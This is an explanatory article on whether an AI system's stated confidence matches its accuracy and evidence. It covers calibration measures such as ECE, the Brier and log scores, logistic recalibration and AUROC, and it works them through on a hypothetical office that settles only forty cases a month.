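# Whether an AI system's stated confidence matches its evidence, and how to measure this with few cases

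## What a stated confidence claims about an answer and its evidence

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, which are built on large language models (programs trained to continue text), can state how confident they are in an answer. They may give a number, such as "85% sure", or a phrase, such as "very likely". Researchers call this stated or verbalized confidence. It can help someone decide whether to accept the answer or look for more information first, but only if it has a known relation to how often the system is right. Researchers study this relation under the name "calibration".

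A hypothetical office decides cases from written files. Each file holds up to four documents, such as an application, a contract, an expert's report and a letter from the other side. A system built on a language model reads the file, writes a conclusion such as "the claim is valid", and states its confidence in that conclusion. Reviewers later establish whether the conclusion was right, but their work is slow and many cases never reach a firm ruling, so the office learns the correct answer for only some tens of cases a month, typically forty. This monthly number of settled cases is the office's case volume, and its small size causes most of the difficulties in judging the system's confidence.

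### What calibration asks

Suppose the office pulls out every settled file on which the system wrote 85%. If the system is calibrated, 85% of those conclusions were right. Likewise, 60% of the conclusions marked 60% and 95% of those marked 95% must be right. The system is overconfident if a smaller share of its conclusions is right than it stated, and underconfident if the share is larger.

Calibration is a property of a set of answers. As Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) point out in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, a single answer is only correct or incorrect. One wrong conclusion marked 85% therefore doesn't show that the system is miscalibrated, since a perfectly calibrated system would be wrong in about 15 of every 100 conclusions it marked 85%. Calibration also depends on which cases the system receives. If the cases get harder and the system still writes 85%, a smaller share of those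 conclusions will be correct, even though the system hasn't changed.

### From rain forecasts to language models

Weather forecasters worked on this problem long before it came up for computer programs. Meteorologists used to credit W. E. Cooke's 1906 work with the first explicit treatment of uncertainty in forecasts, but Murphy (1998), in *The early history of probability forecasts*, traced parts of the reasoning further back. Forecasters expressed uncertainty in words before they used numbers, and the words were ambiguous. Some wrote "chance" of rain when they meant about one in two, others when they meant less than one in five. By 1920 the Weather Bureau office in Roswell, New Mexico, was issuing numerical probabilities for the Pecos Valley, and in 1965 the US National Weather Service began routinely issuing numerical rain probabilities nationwide.

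That routine produced very large sets of probability forecasts, which researchers have evaluated in detail. *Probability forecasting in meteorology*, a review of this history, calls the field unique in this respect. Murphy and Winkler (1977), in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature*, concluded from the American programs that human forecasters can state such probabilities reliably. However, a rain forecaster has an advantage over the office with its files, because the outcome of each daily forecast is known the next day and takes almost no effort to record.

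Before 2022, researchers studied the calibration of language models mostly through the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible next words. Two papers from that year, both on models now several generations old, examined how well a model can judge its own answers, and one had the model put that judgment into words. For that paper, *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to follow its answers to arithmetic questions with a confidence, either a number or one of five labels. They wanted the model to be calibrated, so that answers it assigns 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. To their knowledge, nobody had previously shown a model expressing calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in ordinary language.

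Two months later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic took a different approach in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had a model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and measured the probability it assigned to the word "True" instead of using its written reply. They also trained models to estimate their chance of answering a question correctly before proposing any answer, and tested whether adding a relevant encyclopedia article changed the estimate. The models did not state either kind of estimate to a user in their text. Later research has continued to distinguish confidence stated in the text from confidence computed from the model's probabilities.

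### Four ways to obtain a confidence

The simplest way to get a stated confidence is to prompt the system to add a number between 0 and 100 to its conclusion. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) describes this as the basic form of the method, along with a variant in which the model names its two most likely answers and gives a probability for each. Both forms work with any system that produces text, without access to the model's internals.

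A language model states its confidence by generating text, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token before one is chosen. A stated confidence of "80%" therefore comes with a second number, the probability with which the model produced "80" rather than "70" or "90". Li and colleagues remark that it is unclear which number a reader should trust.

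A verbal label replaces the number with a phrase, usually from a list that evaluators fix in advance. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) used ten phrases, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each standing for a band ten percentage points wide. With such a scale, an evaluator can turn a label back into a number, for instance by taking the middle of its band, as Lin and colleagues did with their five labels. Without one, "very likely" has no definite value. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that people differ widely in what they take phrases like "very confident" to mean.

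An engineer can ignore the written confidence and use token probabilities instead. If the office's system must finish with the letter A for "valid" or B for "invalid", the engineer can read off the probability that the model assigned to A at that point. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) did this with four-option exam questions in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, rescaling the probabilities of the four letters to add up to one.

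The method suits answers that consist of a single token. A free-text answer can be worded in many ways, such as "Washington" or "George Washington, the first US president", and the probability is spread over all of them. Lin and colleagues warned that a low probability may then reflect the number of ways to phrase a claim rather than doubt about it. The true-or-false question used by Kadavath and colleagues avoids this problem because its answer is one word, however long the conclusion being judged. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) lists such self-evaluation as a separate family of methods. In practice, access to token probabilities is often the obstacle. Merdjanovska and colleagues note that some commercial interfaces return a limited number of them and others return none.

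The fourth way is to run the system repeatedly on the same file, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and count how often it reaches the same conclusion. If 17 runs out of 20 end in "valid", the confidence is 85%. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, give 20 as an example of a suitable number of runs. Merdjanovska and colleagues use four, arguing that further runs soon stop helping, although four runs can yield only a few distinct values. Every extra run costs money, especially if the system writes out its reasoning. Agreement also shows only how consistent the system is, so if it misreads the contract in the same way on every run, this method will give 100% confidence to a wrong conclusion.

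*Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) lists two other methods. One trains a second model to predict when the first is right, and the other trains a small classifier on the first model's internal activations. Both typically learn from examples whose correct answer is known, and the office has few of those.

The methods can give different figures for the same file. The system might write 85%, assign a probability of 97% to the letter A, and conclude "valid" in 14 runs out of 20. The person who receives the conclusion normally sees only the written 85%. Steyvers and colleagues observe that people using chatbots in general judge how sure the model is from its language alone, because the interface does not display its internal probabilities. An evaluator may well find one of the hidden figures more accurate, but the reader bases the decision on the one in the text.

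### What a reader takes "85% sure" to mean

Warren and colleagues interviewed eight American users of AI tools in March 2025. They showed them mock-ups of a chatbot conversation about a medication's side effects, some with replies marked as having 85% or 30% confidence, and asked what they thought the indicator was based on. Some participants thought the percentage was the probability that the reply was correct. Others thought it was the proportion of the reply that was accurate, or the proportion that was based on the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked the answer, so she would not need to. Several participants shifted from one interpretation to another during their interview.

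All eight were under thirty, and the group is too small to show how common each reading is. It does show that a bare percentage can be taken to mean several different things. Warren and colleagues point out that someone who reads "85% confident" as "already verified" is likely to check less than someone who reads it as "85% likely correct". Calibration supports only the second reading, because a system can be right on exactly 85% of the files it marks 85% without having verified anything.

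An office reviewer who sees "85% sure" next to a conclusion will probably also assume that the system had the whole case file, though the percentage alone does not show whether it did. This is a conjecture, since the interviews did not cover case files, but most people would expect a colleague who had not yet received the expert's report to say so.

Li and colleagues use the term "evidence state" for a question together with the evidence available at that moment. Each of the office's four documents may be present or absent, so a single case has sixteen possible evidence states, from the question alone to the complete file. A stated confidence is always based on one of these states. In their medical example, a patient who has been tired for two months may seem to have iron deficiency. A physician could stop there, but a careful one orders more blood tests, which may reveal celiac disease,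 an autoimmune condition that prevents the body from absorbing iron properly. If the physician said "85% sure that it is iron deficiency" before those tests, that confidence would be based on little evidence.

Counting the documents in a file does not establish how much of the relevant evidence it contains. The contract alone may decide one case, while in another the remaining three documents may be useless without it. How much of the relevant evidence is present is therefore a separate question from whether this particular system can answer correctly from the file.

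### Two questions and forty cases

We can now ask whether the office system's confidence figure is right on average, and whether it changes with the evidence, falling when an important document is missing and rising when that document arrives.

A system's stated confidence can be calibrated without reflecting differences in the evidence, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose half the files are complete and half lack the expert's report, and a system reaches the right conclusion on 95% of the complete files and 75% of the others. If it states 85% confidence on every file, it is calibrated, because 85% of all its conclusions are right. But a reviewer with an incomplete file sees 85% when the chance of a correct conclusion is 75%, and the figure gives the reviewer no reason to wait for the report. Suppose a second system is equally accurate but states 99% on complete files and 79% on incomplete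 ones. Its confidence and its accuracy both drop by 20 points when the report is missing, but every figure it states is four points too high.

Li and colleagues therefore treat the two as separate requirements. Similarly, for conversations in which hints arrive one after another, Zhang and colleagues require confidence to match accuracy at each stage and to rise as useful information accumulates.

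With forty settled cases a month, neither question is easy to answer. If the system spreads its stated confidences evenly over four values, one of them 85%, about ten files will get that value. Ten files can't be exactly 85% correct, since eight right is 80% and nine is 90%. By chance, seven might also be right one month and all ten the next, even if the system hasn't changed. Academic researchers seldom work with so few cases. Steyvers and colleagues started with a bank of 14,042 exam questions with known answers. At forty cases a month, the office would need more than 29 years to collect as many, far longer than it would keep the system. Some faults show up in a single file, such as a conclusion that cites a document the file doesn't contain. An office can screen for those with pass/fail checks, or discrete gates, before it uses its settled cases to measure calibration.

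The shortage of files makes the second question harder to answer than the first. There can be as many as sixteen evidence states, so forty files would give two or three per state if spread evenly, and in practice some states will have none. Comparing incomplete files with complete ones doesn't isolate the effect of a missing document. Files that arrive without an expert's report may come from more tangled disputes, and the system might do worse on those even with the report. To separate the two effects, the office needs the same case with and without the document. Ordinary work rarely supplies such pairs, so someone has to remove the document and run the system again.

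## How calibration is defined and measured

To measure calibration, an evaluator needs a precise version of the requirement that 85% of the conclusions marked 85% are right. Let $C$ be the confidence the system states for a file, and let $Y$ be 1 if its conclusion is right and 0 if it is wrong. The system is calibrated if

$$P(Y=1 \mid C=c)=c \quad \text{for every confidence } c \text{ that it states.}$$

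The left side is the probability that a conclusion is right, given that the system gave it confidence $c$. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set the same condition for networks that classify images and documents. They point out that when confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, almost no two cases share a value, so evaluators can only estimate this probability from a finite set of cases.

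Some measures test only part of the condition. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish four levels for models that predict a patient's risk of disease. Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equals the share of patients who have the disease. Weak calibration also requires that predictions are not, on average, too extreme or too close to the average risk. Moderate calibration is the condition in the formula above. Strong calibration requires the prediction to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which Van Calster and colleagues consider unattainable.

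### The reliability diagram

Suppose the office has collected 100 settled files, and the system only ever stated 60%, 80% or 95%.

| Stated confidence | Files | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 11 | 55% | 5 points |
| 80% | 40 | 28 | 70% | 10 points |
| 95% | 40 | 34 | 85% | 10 points |
| All files (mean 82%) | 100 | 73 | 73% | 9 points |

To draw a reliability diagram, an evaluator groups files with the same or similar confidence and plots one point per group, with the mean confidence on the horizontal axis and the share the system got right on the vertical axis. The diagonal from 0 to 100% marks perfect calibration. The office's three points, at (60, 55), (80, 70) and (95, 85), all lie below it, so the system is overconfident at every level it uses. Points above the diagonal would mean underconfidence.

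As Guo and colleagues note, a reliability diagram doesn't show how many cases each point contains, so evaluators often put a bar chart of the counts underneath. In *Smooth ECE*, Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024) trace the diagram to tables that Hallenbeck compiled for weather forecasts in 1920, which grouped probabilities in the same way.

### Expected calibration error and the average gap

The expected calibration error, or ECE, reduces the diagram to one number. It is the average vertical distance between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of files in each group:

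$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,\bigl|\bar y_k-\bar c_k\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the total number of files, $n_k$ is the number in group $k$, $\bar y_k$ is the share right in that group, and $\bar c_k$ is its mean confidence. For the office, this gives 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.09. Guo and colleagues also use the maximum calibration error, which is the largest distance in any group, here 0.10. They suggest it for high-risk uses, where one badly miscalibrated range could do harm even when the average error is small.

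The average gap is the mean stated confidence minus the overall share right, 0.82 − 0.73 = 0.09, and it needs no groups. Medical statisticians call this comparison calibration-in-the-large. The gap's sign shows whether the system is overconfident or underconfident on average, which the ECE can't show because it ignores the direction of each distance.

The two measures give the same value here only because all three groups are overconfident. Suppose a second system states the same confidences on the same files, but gets 15 of its 20 conclusions right at 60% confidence (75%), 27 of 40 at 80% (67.5%), and all 40 at 95%. It is right 82 times out of 100 and its mean confidence is 82%, so its average gap is zero. But it is underconfident at 60% and 95% and overconfident at 80%, so its ECE is 0.10, slightly worse than the first system's.

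### How the choice of bins changes the result

With only three distinct confidences, the evaluator can group the files that share the same one. If the system wrote values such as 81%, 83% and 84.5%, the evaluator would have to decide which files belong together. Evaluators usually divide the scale from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width, called bins. According to *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022), researchers most often use fifteen bins.

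The result depends on the number of bins. With ten equal-width bins, the rival system's three confidences fall into different bins and its ECE is 0.10. With four bins, 80% and 95% fall into the same bin, their errors partly cancel, and the ECE drops to 0.06. With two bins, all 100 files fall into the upper bin and the ECE is zero. The first system's ECE is 0.09 in all three cases because its errors are all in the same direction and can't cancel.

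Equal-width binning can also leave some bins nearly empty and others crowded. Equal-count bins avoid this because each holds the same number of cases. Roelofs and colleagues simulated models whose true calibration error they knew, and equal-count bins gave estimates closer to it than equal-width bins did. Equal-count bins work less well when a system states only a few round numbers. Dividing the office's 100 files into five bins of twenty, for example, would mean splitting the forty files marked 80% into two arbitrary halves. Treating each stated value as its own group is more sensible for such a system. Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues (2023) note in their review of earlier work, in *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors*, that no single scheme works best everywhere.

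Small changes in the bins can greatly alter a diagram of real data. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal-width bins. The three diagrams looked drastically different, and one had a sharp spike where a bin held very few forecasts.

### Isotonic regression and kernel smoothing

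Dimitriadis and colleagues therefore let the data determine the bins. Their method, CORP, assumes that the share of correct answers never falls as stated confidence rises. It starts with the share at each distinct confidence level, from lowest to highest. Whenever a share is lower than the one before it, CORP merges the two groups and recalculates their joint share, repeating until no decreases remain. Statisticians call the result an isotonic regression and the merging procedure the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm.

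In the office's table, the shares already rise from 55% to 70% to 85%, so CORP merges nothing. The rival system's shares fall from 75% to 67.5% between the first two groups, so CORP merges those 60 files, 42 of which are right, and draws a flat line at 70% across both confidence levels. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a number of bins, and anyone who repeats the analysis on the same data gets the same diagram.

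CORP assumes that the true curve never falls, so if the rival really is right more often at 60% than at 80%, CORP hides that fault. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) warns that isotonic regression gives poorer results when the true curve is not monotone. Roelofs and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a model trained to assign high probability to the correct answers should, with unlimited data, have a rising curve. This argument gives less support for assuming a rising curve when a language model writes its confidence as a percentage in its text, because that percentage is not one of the probabilities the model was trained on.

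Błasiok and Nakkiran instead keep the whole range of confidences and smooth over it. They object that the ECE can jump after a tiny change in the confidences. Suppose a system is right on 50 of 100 files and states 50% on all of them, so its ECE is zero. It then changes to 51% on the files it gets right and 49% on those it gets wrong. It is now right on all the files in the 51% group and none in the 49% group, so the ECE rises to 0.49, although each confidence moved by only one percentage point and the new confidences are more informative.

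Their measure, SmoothECE, takes the difference between outcome and confidence for each file and averages it over files with nearby confidences, giving closer ones more weight:

$$\mathrm{smECE}_\sigma=\int_0^1\left|\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}K_\sigma(t,c_i)\,(y_i-c_i)\right|dt$$

The weight $K_\sigma$ is a bell curve around each confidence, and the bandwidth $\sigma$ sets its width. The method reflects the curve at 0 and 1 so that none of it falls outside the scale. In the example with 49% and 51%, a bandwidth of 0.05 gives a calibration error of about 0.08 instead of 0.49. The error for the office's system is 0.09 at any bandwidth, again because its errors don't cancel.

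A wider bandwidth can lower the measured error but never raise it, so evaluators need a rule for choosing the bandwidth. Błasiok and Nakkiran compute it from the data, which makes the amount of smoothing proportional to the calibration error they report. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), a study of language models, instead fixes the bandwidth at 0.05 to keep its results comparable with earlier work that used bins of that width, although this slightly weakens the mathematical guarantees. In *Metrics of Calibration for Probabilistic Predictions*, Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022) avoid choosing a width by plotting cumulative differences. The evaluator goes through the cases in order of confidence and keeps a running total of outcomes minus confidences. A steep stretch of the line marks a range of confidence where the system is miscalibrated.

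Błasiok and Nakkiran observe that the binned ECE remains the most popular measure despite these alternatives. They attribute this partly to how easily a reader can see it in the diagram.

### The Brier score and its three parts

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a different kind of measure in 1950. It scores each case separately and then takes the average, so it needs no bins:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

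A right conclusion marked 95% scores (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, and a wrong one scores 0.95² = 0.9025. Lower scores are better. The average over the office's 100 files is 0.193.

That number is hard to interpret alone. In 1973 Murphy, who later wrote the history of early probability forecasts, split it into three parts:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-c_k)^2}_{\text{calibration: }0.0085}-\underbrace{\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}(\bar y_k-\bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution: }0.0126}+\underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{outcome variance: }0.1971}$$

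The calibration term squares the distances from the diagonal that the ECE uses, so large errors count for more. Resolution measures how far the groups' shares lie from the overall share $\bar y$, which is 73% here. It lowers the score because confidences are useful when they separate files with a high chance of success from files with a low chance. The outcome variance is the score for stating 73% on every file.

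If the office replaced its confidences of 60%, 80% and 95% with 55%, 70% and 85%, the calibration term would fall to zero and the score would fall from 0.193 to 0.1845. The resolution would stay at 0.0126, because the files would remain in the same three groups. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* (Charpentier and Fernandes Machado, 2026) shows that, in general, recalculating a confidence from its old value can remove miscalibration but can't recover information that the old value left out.

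A reliability diagram doesn't show this lost information. Suppose that half the files marked 80% are complete and have a 90% chance of a correct conclusion, and the other half are incomplete and have a 50% chance. Together they give the 70% in the table. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the resulting addition to the Brier score the grouping term. Here it would be 0.016, nearly twice the calibration term, and an evaluator could find it only by separating the complete files from the incomplete ones.

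Murphy's formula is exact if each group contains a single stated value, but not if the evaluator puts different values into one bin. Dimitriadis and colleagues solve this by comparing the original score with the score after isotonic regression, which gives three parts that always add up. Their parts equal Murphy's for the office's table, because the shares rise with confidence. The rain forecasts for Niamey in their paper show how the parts can explain a bad score. The leading European ensemble, a set of 52 parallel simulations, scored 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for stating the average rain frequency every day. Its resolution was a respectable 0.044, but its miscalibration was 0.066. A simple statistical forecast based on past data scored 0.206.

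Outcome variance is the same for weather forecasters who predict the same days, but it can differ between AI systems that answer the same questions, because the outcome is whether each system's own conclusion was right. A system that is right 95% of the time has the same outcome variance, 0.0475, as one that is wrong 95% of the time. A system that gave only wrong conclusions and assigned each one 0% confidence would get a perfect Brier score. Evaluators who compare systems therefore need to report accuracy alongside the Brier score.

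### Why some scores reward honest probabilities

Suppose the system's conclusion on a file has a 70% chance of being right, and the system states a confidence $x$. Its expected Brier penalty is

$$0.7(1-x)^2+0.3x^2=(x-0.7)^2+0.21.$$

The expected penalty is smallest, at 0.21, when $x$ is exactly 0.7. Stating 0.95 instead would raise it to about 0.27. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if stating the true probability always gives a lower expected penalty than stating any other probability.

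Some plausible penalties lack this property. If the penalty were the plain distance between confidence and outcome, its expected value would be 0.7 − 0.4$x$, so the system would do best by stating 100%. Counting an error whenever the confidence falls on the wrong side of 50% neither rewards nor penalises exaggeration, since it treats 51% and 99% the same. Dimitriadis and colleagues class that score as proper but not strictly proper.

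ECE doesn't measure how well a system separates the files it is likely to get right from those it is likely to get wrong. A system that stated 73% confidence on every file and was right on 73 of 100 would have an ECE of zero, and so would one that stated 55%, 70% or 85% depending on the file and was right at those rates. The second system would have the better Brier score, 0.1845 against 0.1971 (lower is better).

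### The log score

The log score, also called log loss or cross-entropy, is the other strictly proper score in common use:

$$\mathrm{Log}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[y_i\ln c_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-c_i)\bigr]$$

The logarithmic score penalises each file by the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the system gave to what happened. The penalty for a wrong conclusion is 1.6 if the system marked it 80%, 3.0 at 95% and 4.6 at 99%. At 100% the penalty is infinite, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. Language models do write 100%, so an evaluator must cap the confidence, and the choice of cap affects the result. A wrong conclusion marked 100% gets a penalty of 4.6 with a cap of 99% and 6.9 with a cap of 99.9%.

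The office's system has a log score of 0.591. Popordanoska and colleagues show that every proper score, like the Brier score, splits into a calibration error and a remainder. The log score's calibration term is 0.040 here, and 70% of it comes from the files marked 95%. The files marked 80% and those marked 95% contribute equally to the Brier score's calibration term, because both groups are ten points off. The log score penalizes a ten-point gap much more near certainty. At 95%, the system implied that one file in twenty would fail, and three in twenty failed.

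As a result, the system's confidences do slightly better than always stating 73% on the Brier score (0.193 versus 0.197) but slightly worse on the log score (0.591 versus 0.583). Both scores are strictly proper, so each would rank the true probabilities first, but they can rank two imperfect sets of confidences differently. The log score suits an office whose main concern is confident mistakes.

Researchers can also use the log score to detect overconfidence when accuracy looks good. Guo and colleagues found a stretch of an image classifier's training in which its error rate fell from 29% to 27% while its log score on test images got worse. The training that improved its classifications was making its probabilities less accurate.

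Like the Brier score, the log score reflects both the system's faults and the difficulty of the cases. A score of 0.591 doesn't show how low a perfect forecaster could have scored on the same files. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) remove this ambiguity by generating artificial memos about paper reviews, information leaks and company defaults from rules they wrote. This lets them calculate the exact probability of each outcome given the facts in the memo, such as 86% for the acceptance of one submission, and subtract the unavoidable part of the log score. Real case files have one outcome each and don't come with this exact probability.

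### The slope and intercept of a logistic recalibration

An evaluator can also fit a curve to all the files at once. The standard choice is a logistic regression on the log odds. A confidence of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and the log odds are the logarithm of 4. The regression estimates an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$ in

$$\ln\frac{P(Y=1)}{1-P(Y=1)}=a+b\,\ln\frac{c}{1-c}.$$

A calibrated system has an intercept of $a=0$ and a slope of $b=1$. For the office's 100 files, the fit gives a slope of 0.60 and an intercept of −0.01. A slope below 1 means that the stated confidences are too extreme. A stated confidence of 95% implies odds of 19 to 1, which the fitted curve reduces to about 6 to 1, or 85%.

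Evaluators use the word "intercept" for two different numbers, and *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* gives equations for both. In the regression above, the intercept of −0.01 applies to a stated confidence of 50%, where the log odds are zero, but the office's system never states 50%. Someone who saw only that number might conclude that the system wasn't overconfident. To measure general overconfidence, an evaluator fixes the slope at 1 and estimates the intercept alone. For the office this gives −0.60, which means the actual odds of being right are roughly 55% of the stated odds.

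Van Calster and colleagues warn that a good slope and intercept don't guarantee a curve close to the diagonal. For example, the rival system has a slope of 1.02 and an intercept of zero with the slope fixed at 1, but its conclusions marked 60% are right 75% of the time. The slope and intercept can describe a shift and a stretch, but not a curve that lies above the diagonal, dips below it and rises above it again. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, argue that the slope doesn't necessarily measure calibration, though 30 of the 40 papers they reviewed explicitly interpreted it that way. The regression also fails for a system that states only one value, since a slope needs at least two. It needs the same cap on 100% as the log score.

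### AUROC measures ranking

Many studies of AI confidence report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) alongside the ECE. Medical researchers also call the AUROC the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines it as the share of all possible pairs of one case with the outcome and one without in which the case with the outcome had the higher predicted probability. Here, the outcome is a correct conclusion.

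The office has 73 right and 27 wrong conclusions, which make 1,971 pairs of one right and one wrong conclusion. The right conclusion has the higher confidence in 966 pairs, the wrong one does in 366, and the two are equal in 639. If each tie counts as half, the AUROC is 0.65. Random confidences would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. If the system had stated 10%, 11% and 12% instead of 60%, 80% and 95%, its AUROC would still be 0.65, even though its confidence would be far too low. AUROC can therefore help a reviewer decide which conclusions to check first, but it cannot show whether conclusions stated with 95% confidence are correct 95% of the time.

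Van Calster and colleagues describe a case in which this difference would affect treatment. Researchers tested two models of ten-year heart disease risk on two million British patients. NICE Framingham had a slightly higher AUROC than QRISK2-2011 (0.776 versus 0.771), but it overestimated the risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, it would overtreat patients, selecting 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, compared with 110 for QRISK2-2011. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a 2024 guide to 32 performance measures, recommends reporting discrimination (the medical term for ranking) and calibration separately, because overall scores such as the Brier score mix the two.

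### Scoring words instead of numbers

An evaluator can apply all the measures above to a label such as "likely" by assigning it a number in advance, for instance the middle of its band, but the results then depend on that number as well as on the system. Suppose the office's 40 files marked 80% had been marked "likely" instead, with the other confidences unchanged. If the evaluator sets "likely" at 80%, the ECE is 0.09. At 70%, it is 0.05, although the system's output is the same. The assigned number is easiest to defend if the system's instructions stated what each word should mean, because the evaluator is then judging the system by a scale it was given.

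The other approach is to leave the word undefined and estimate how often the conclusions it describes are right. "Likely" conclusions were right on 28 of 40 files, so for this system and this kind of file the word means about 70%. Guo and colleagues describe the same procedure for numerical confidence, called histogram binning, in which the share of correct predictions in each bin becomes the new confidence for that bin. The office would have to check the 70% against later files, because the calibration error on the original 40 is zero by construction.

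The evaluator can answer some questions without assigning a number to "likely". They can compute the AUROC if the labels have a clear order, and the resolution from the shares alone. The office should still print the measured 70% beside the word, because readers differ in what they take it to mean.

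## Complete evidence, sufficient evidence and confidence that follows the evidence

Every measure described so far uses only the stated confidences and the outcomes. To test whether confidence follows the evidence, an evaluator also has to describe the evidence. Everyday phrases such as "a thin file" or "enough to go on" are too vague for this, because they can refer to at least four different things.

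### Amount, completeness, sufficiency and the chance of being right

The amount of evidence is easy to count, in documents, pages or minutes of video, but it can mislead. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, varied the amount by showing a model either up to 18 frames of a short video or only six. Some questions were about who or what was in the scene, which a single frame can show. Others were about the order of events, and for those the missing frames could matter a great deal.

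Completeness is the share of the relevant evidence that is present. It depends on the question, since a contract alone may settle one dispute but be of little use in another.

Sufficiency also depends on the system. Li and colleagues define it as the probability that a particular system answers correctly from a given set of evidence, and they estimate it from how often the system is right over several attempts. They gave four language models the same diagnostic cases, based on questions from the US medical licensing exam, with various parts of each case missing. The weakest model was right 44% of the time on average and the strongest 71%, so equally complete evidence was more often sufficient for the stronger model.

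A system's chance of being right can differ between conclusions. Suppose it reads 100 similar files. It writes "valid" on 80 and is right on 68 of them (85%). It writes "invalid" on the other 20 and is right on 12 (60%). Its overall success rate is 80%, but a reviewer who receives the conclusion "invalid" should see a confidence of 60%. Li and colleagues have the model estimate its chance of success before it answers, so their figure corresponds to the 80%. The office's system writes its conclusion before it states its confidence. An evaluator can still apply Li and colleagues' test to it, because 85% and 60%, weighted by how often each conclusion occurs, average to 80%.

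Evidence can be complete and still not be sufficient for a model to answer correctly. Li and colleagues asked a model when the party that Alaska generally supports took control of the body that determines the rules of the US House and Senate. They gave it three paragraphs, which established that Alaska votes Republican, that the Senate sets its own rules, and that the Republicans regained the Senate in January 2015. The model had everything it needed, but it answered correctly in two tries out of ten, and in three out of ten on a similar question.

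An incomplete file can also be sufficient. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues, which found that models often answer correctly from a text that lacks the necessary information. For example, if a file lacks the page with the legal deadline, the system may still know the deadline from its training.

Other researchers define sufficient evidence differently. Zhang and colleagues ask the model for the probability that its answer is the only one that fits the clues so far. In one of their guessing games, the clues are that a city is inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia, and the hidden answer is Bogor in Indonesia. A model that guesses Bogor is right, but other cities fit the same clues, so by their standard its confidence should be low. Ortiz uses the term "warrant" for how well an ideal reasoner could predict the answer from the available evidence, and proposes that a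 system's confidence should never exceed warrant.

These definitions suit different purposes. The entailment test of Zhang and colleagues helps someone who needs a conclusion that the documents themselves support, such as a judge who must give reasons. Warrant shows how much more a better system could conclude from the same file. A reviewer deciding whether to accept this system's conclusion needs this system's success rate, because the system may be wrong half the time even on cases an ideal reader could solve.

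### Keynes on the weight of an argument

*A Treatise on Probability* (1921), by the economist John Maynard Keynes, distinguishes the probability of a conclusion from the weight of the evidence. In his account, probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while weight depends on the total amount of relevant evidence, whichever way it points. A relevant new document always adds weight, but it may raise, lower or leave unchanged the probability.

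Keynes illustrated this with two urns. One contains black and white balls in equal numbers. The other contains them in an unknown proportion, and each ball is as likely to be black as white. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, but the argument for that figure has more weight for the first urn. Keynes held that greater weight does not make an argument more likely to be right. Each probability correctly states what the available evidence supports, and later evidence doesn't show that the earlier figure was a mistake. He returned to the distinction in his economics. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) cites a footnote in his *General Theory* where he explains that by "very uncertain" he does not mean "very improbable".

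A file also carries the same weight for the conclusion that a claim is valid as for the conclusion that it is invalid, even when the probabilities are 85% and 15%. An office can therefore describe how complete a file is before anyone has reached a conclusion about it.

Measuring weight is harder. Keynes thought that people could compare the weights of two arguments only in a limited set of cases, mainly when both have the same conclusion and one has all the other's evidence and more. The office's four documents give sixteen evidence states, which form 120 pairs. If every document is relevant, this rule can compare the 65 pairs in which one state includes the other. It can't compare the remaining 55, such as the contract alone against the expert's report alone. A figure such as "75% complete" would need a scale for how much each document counts.

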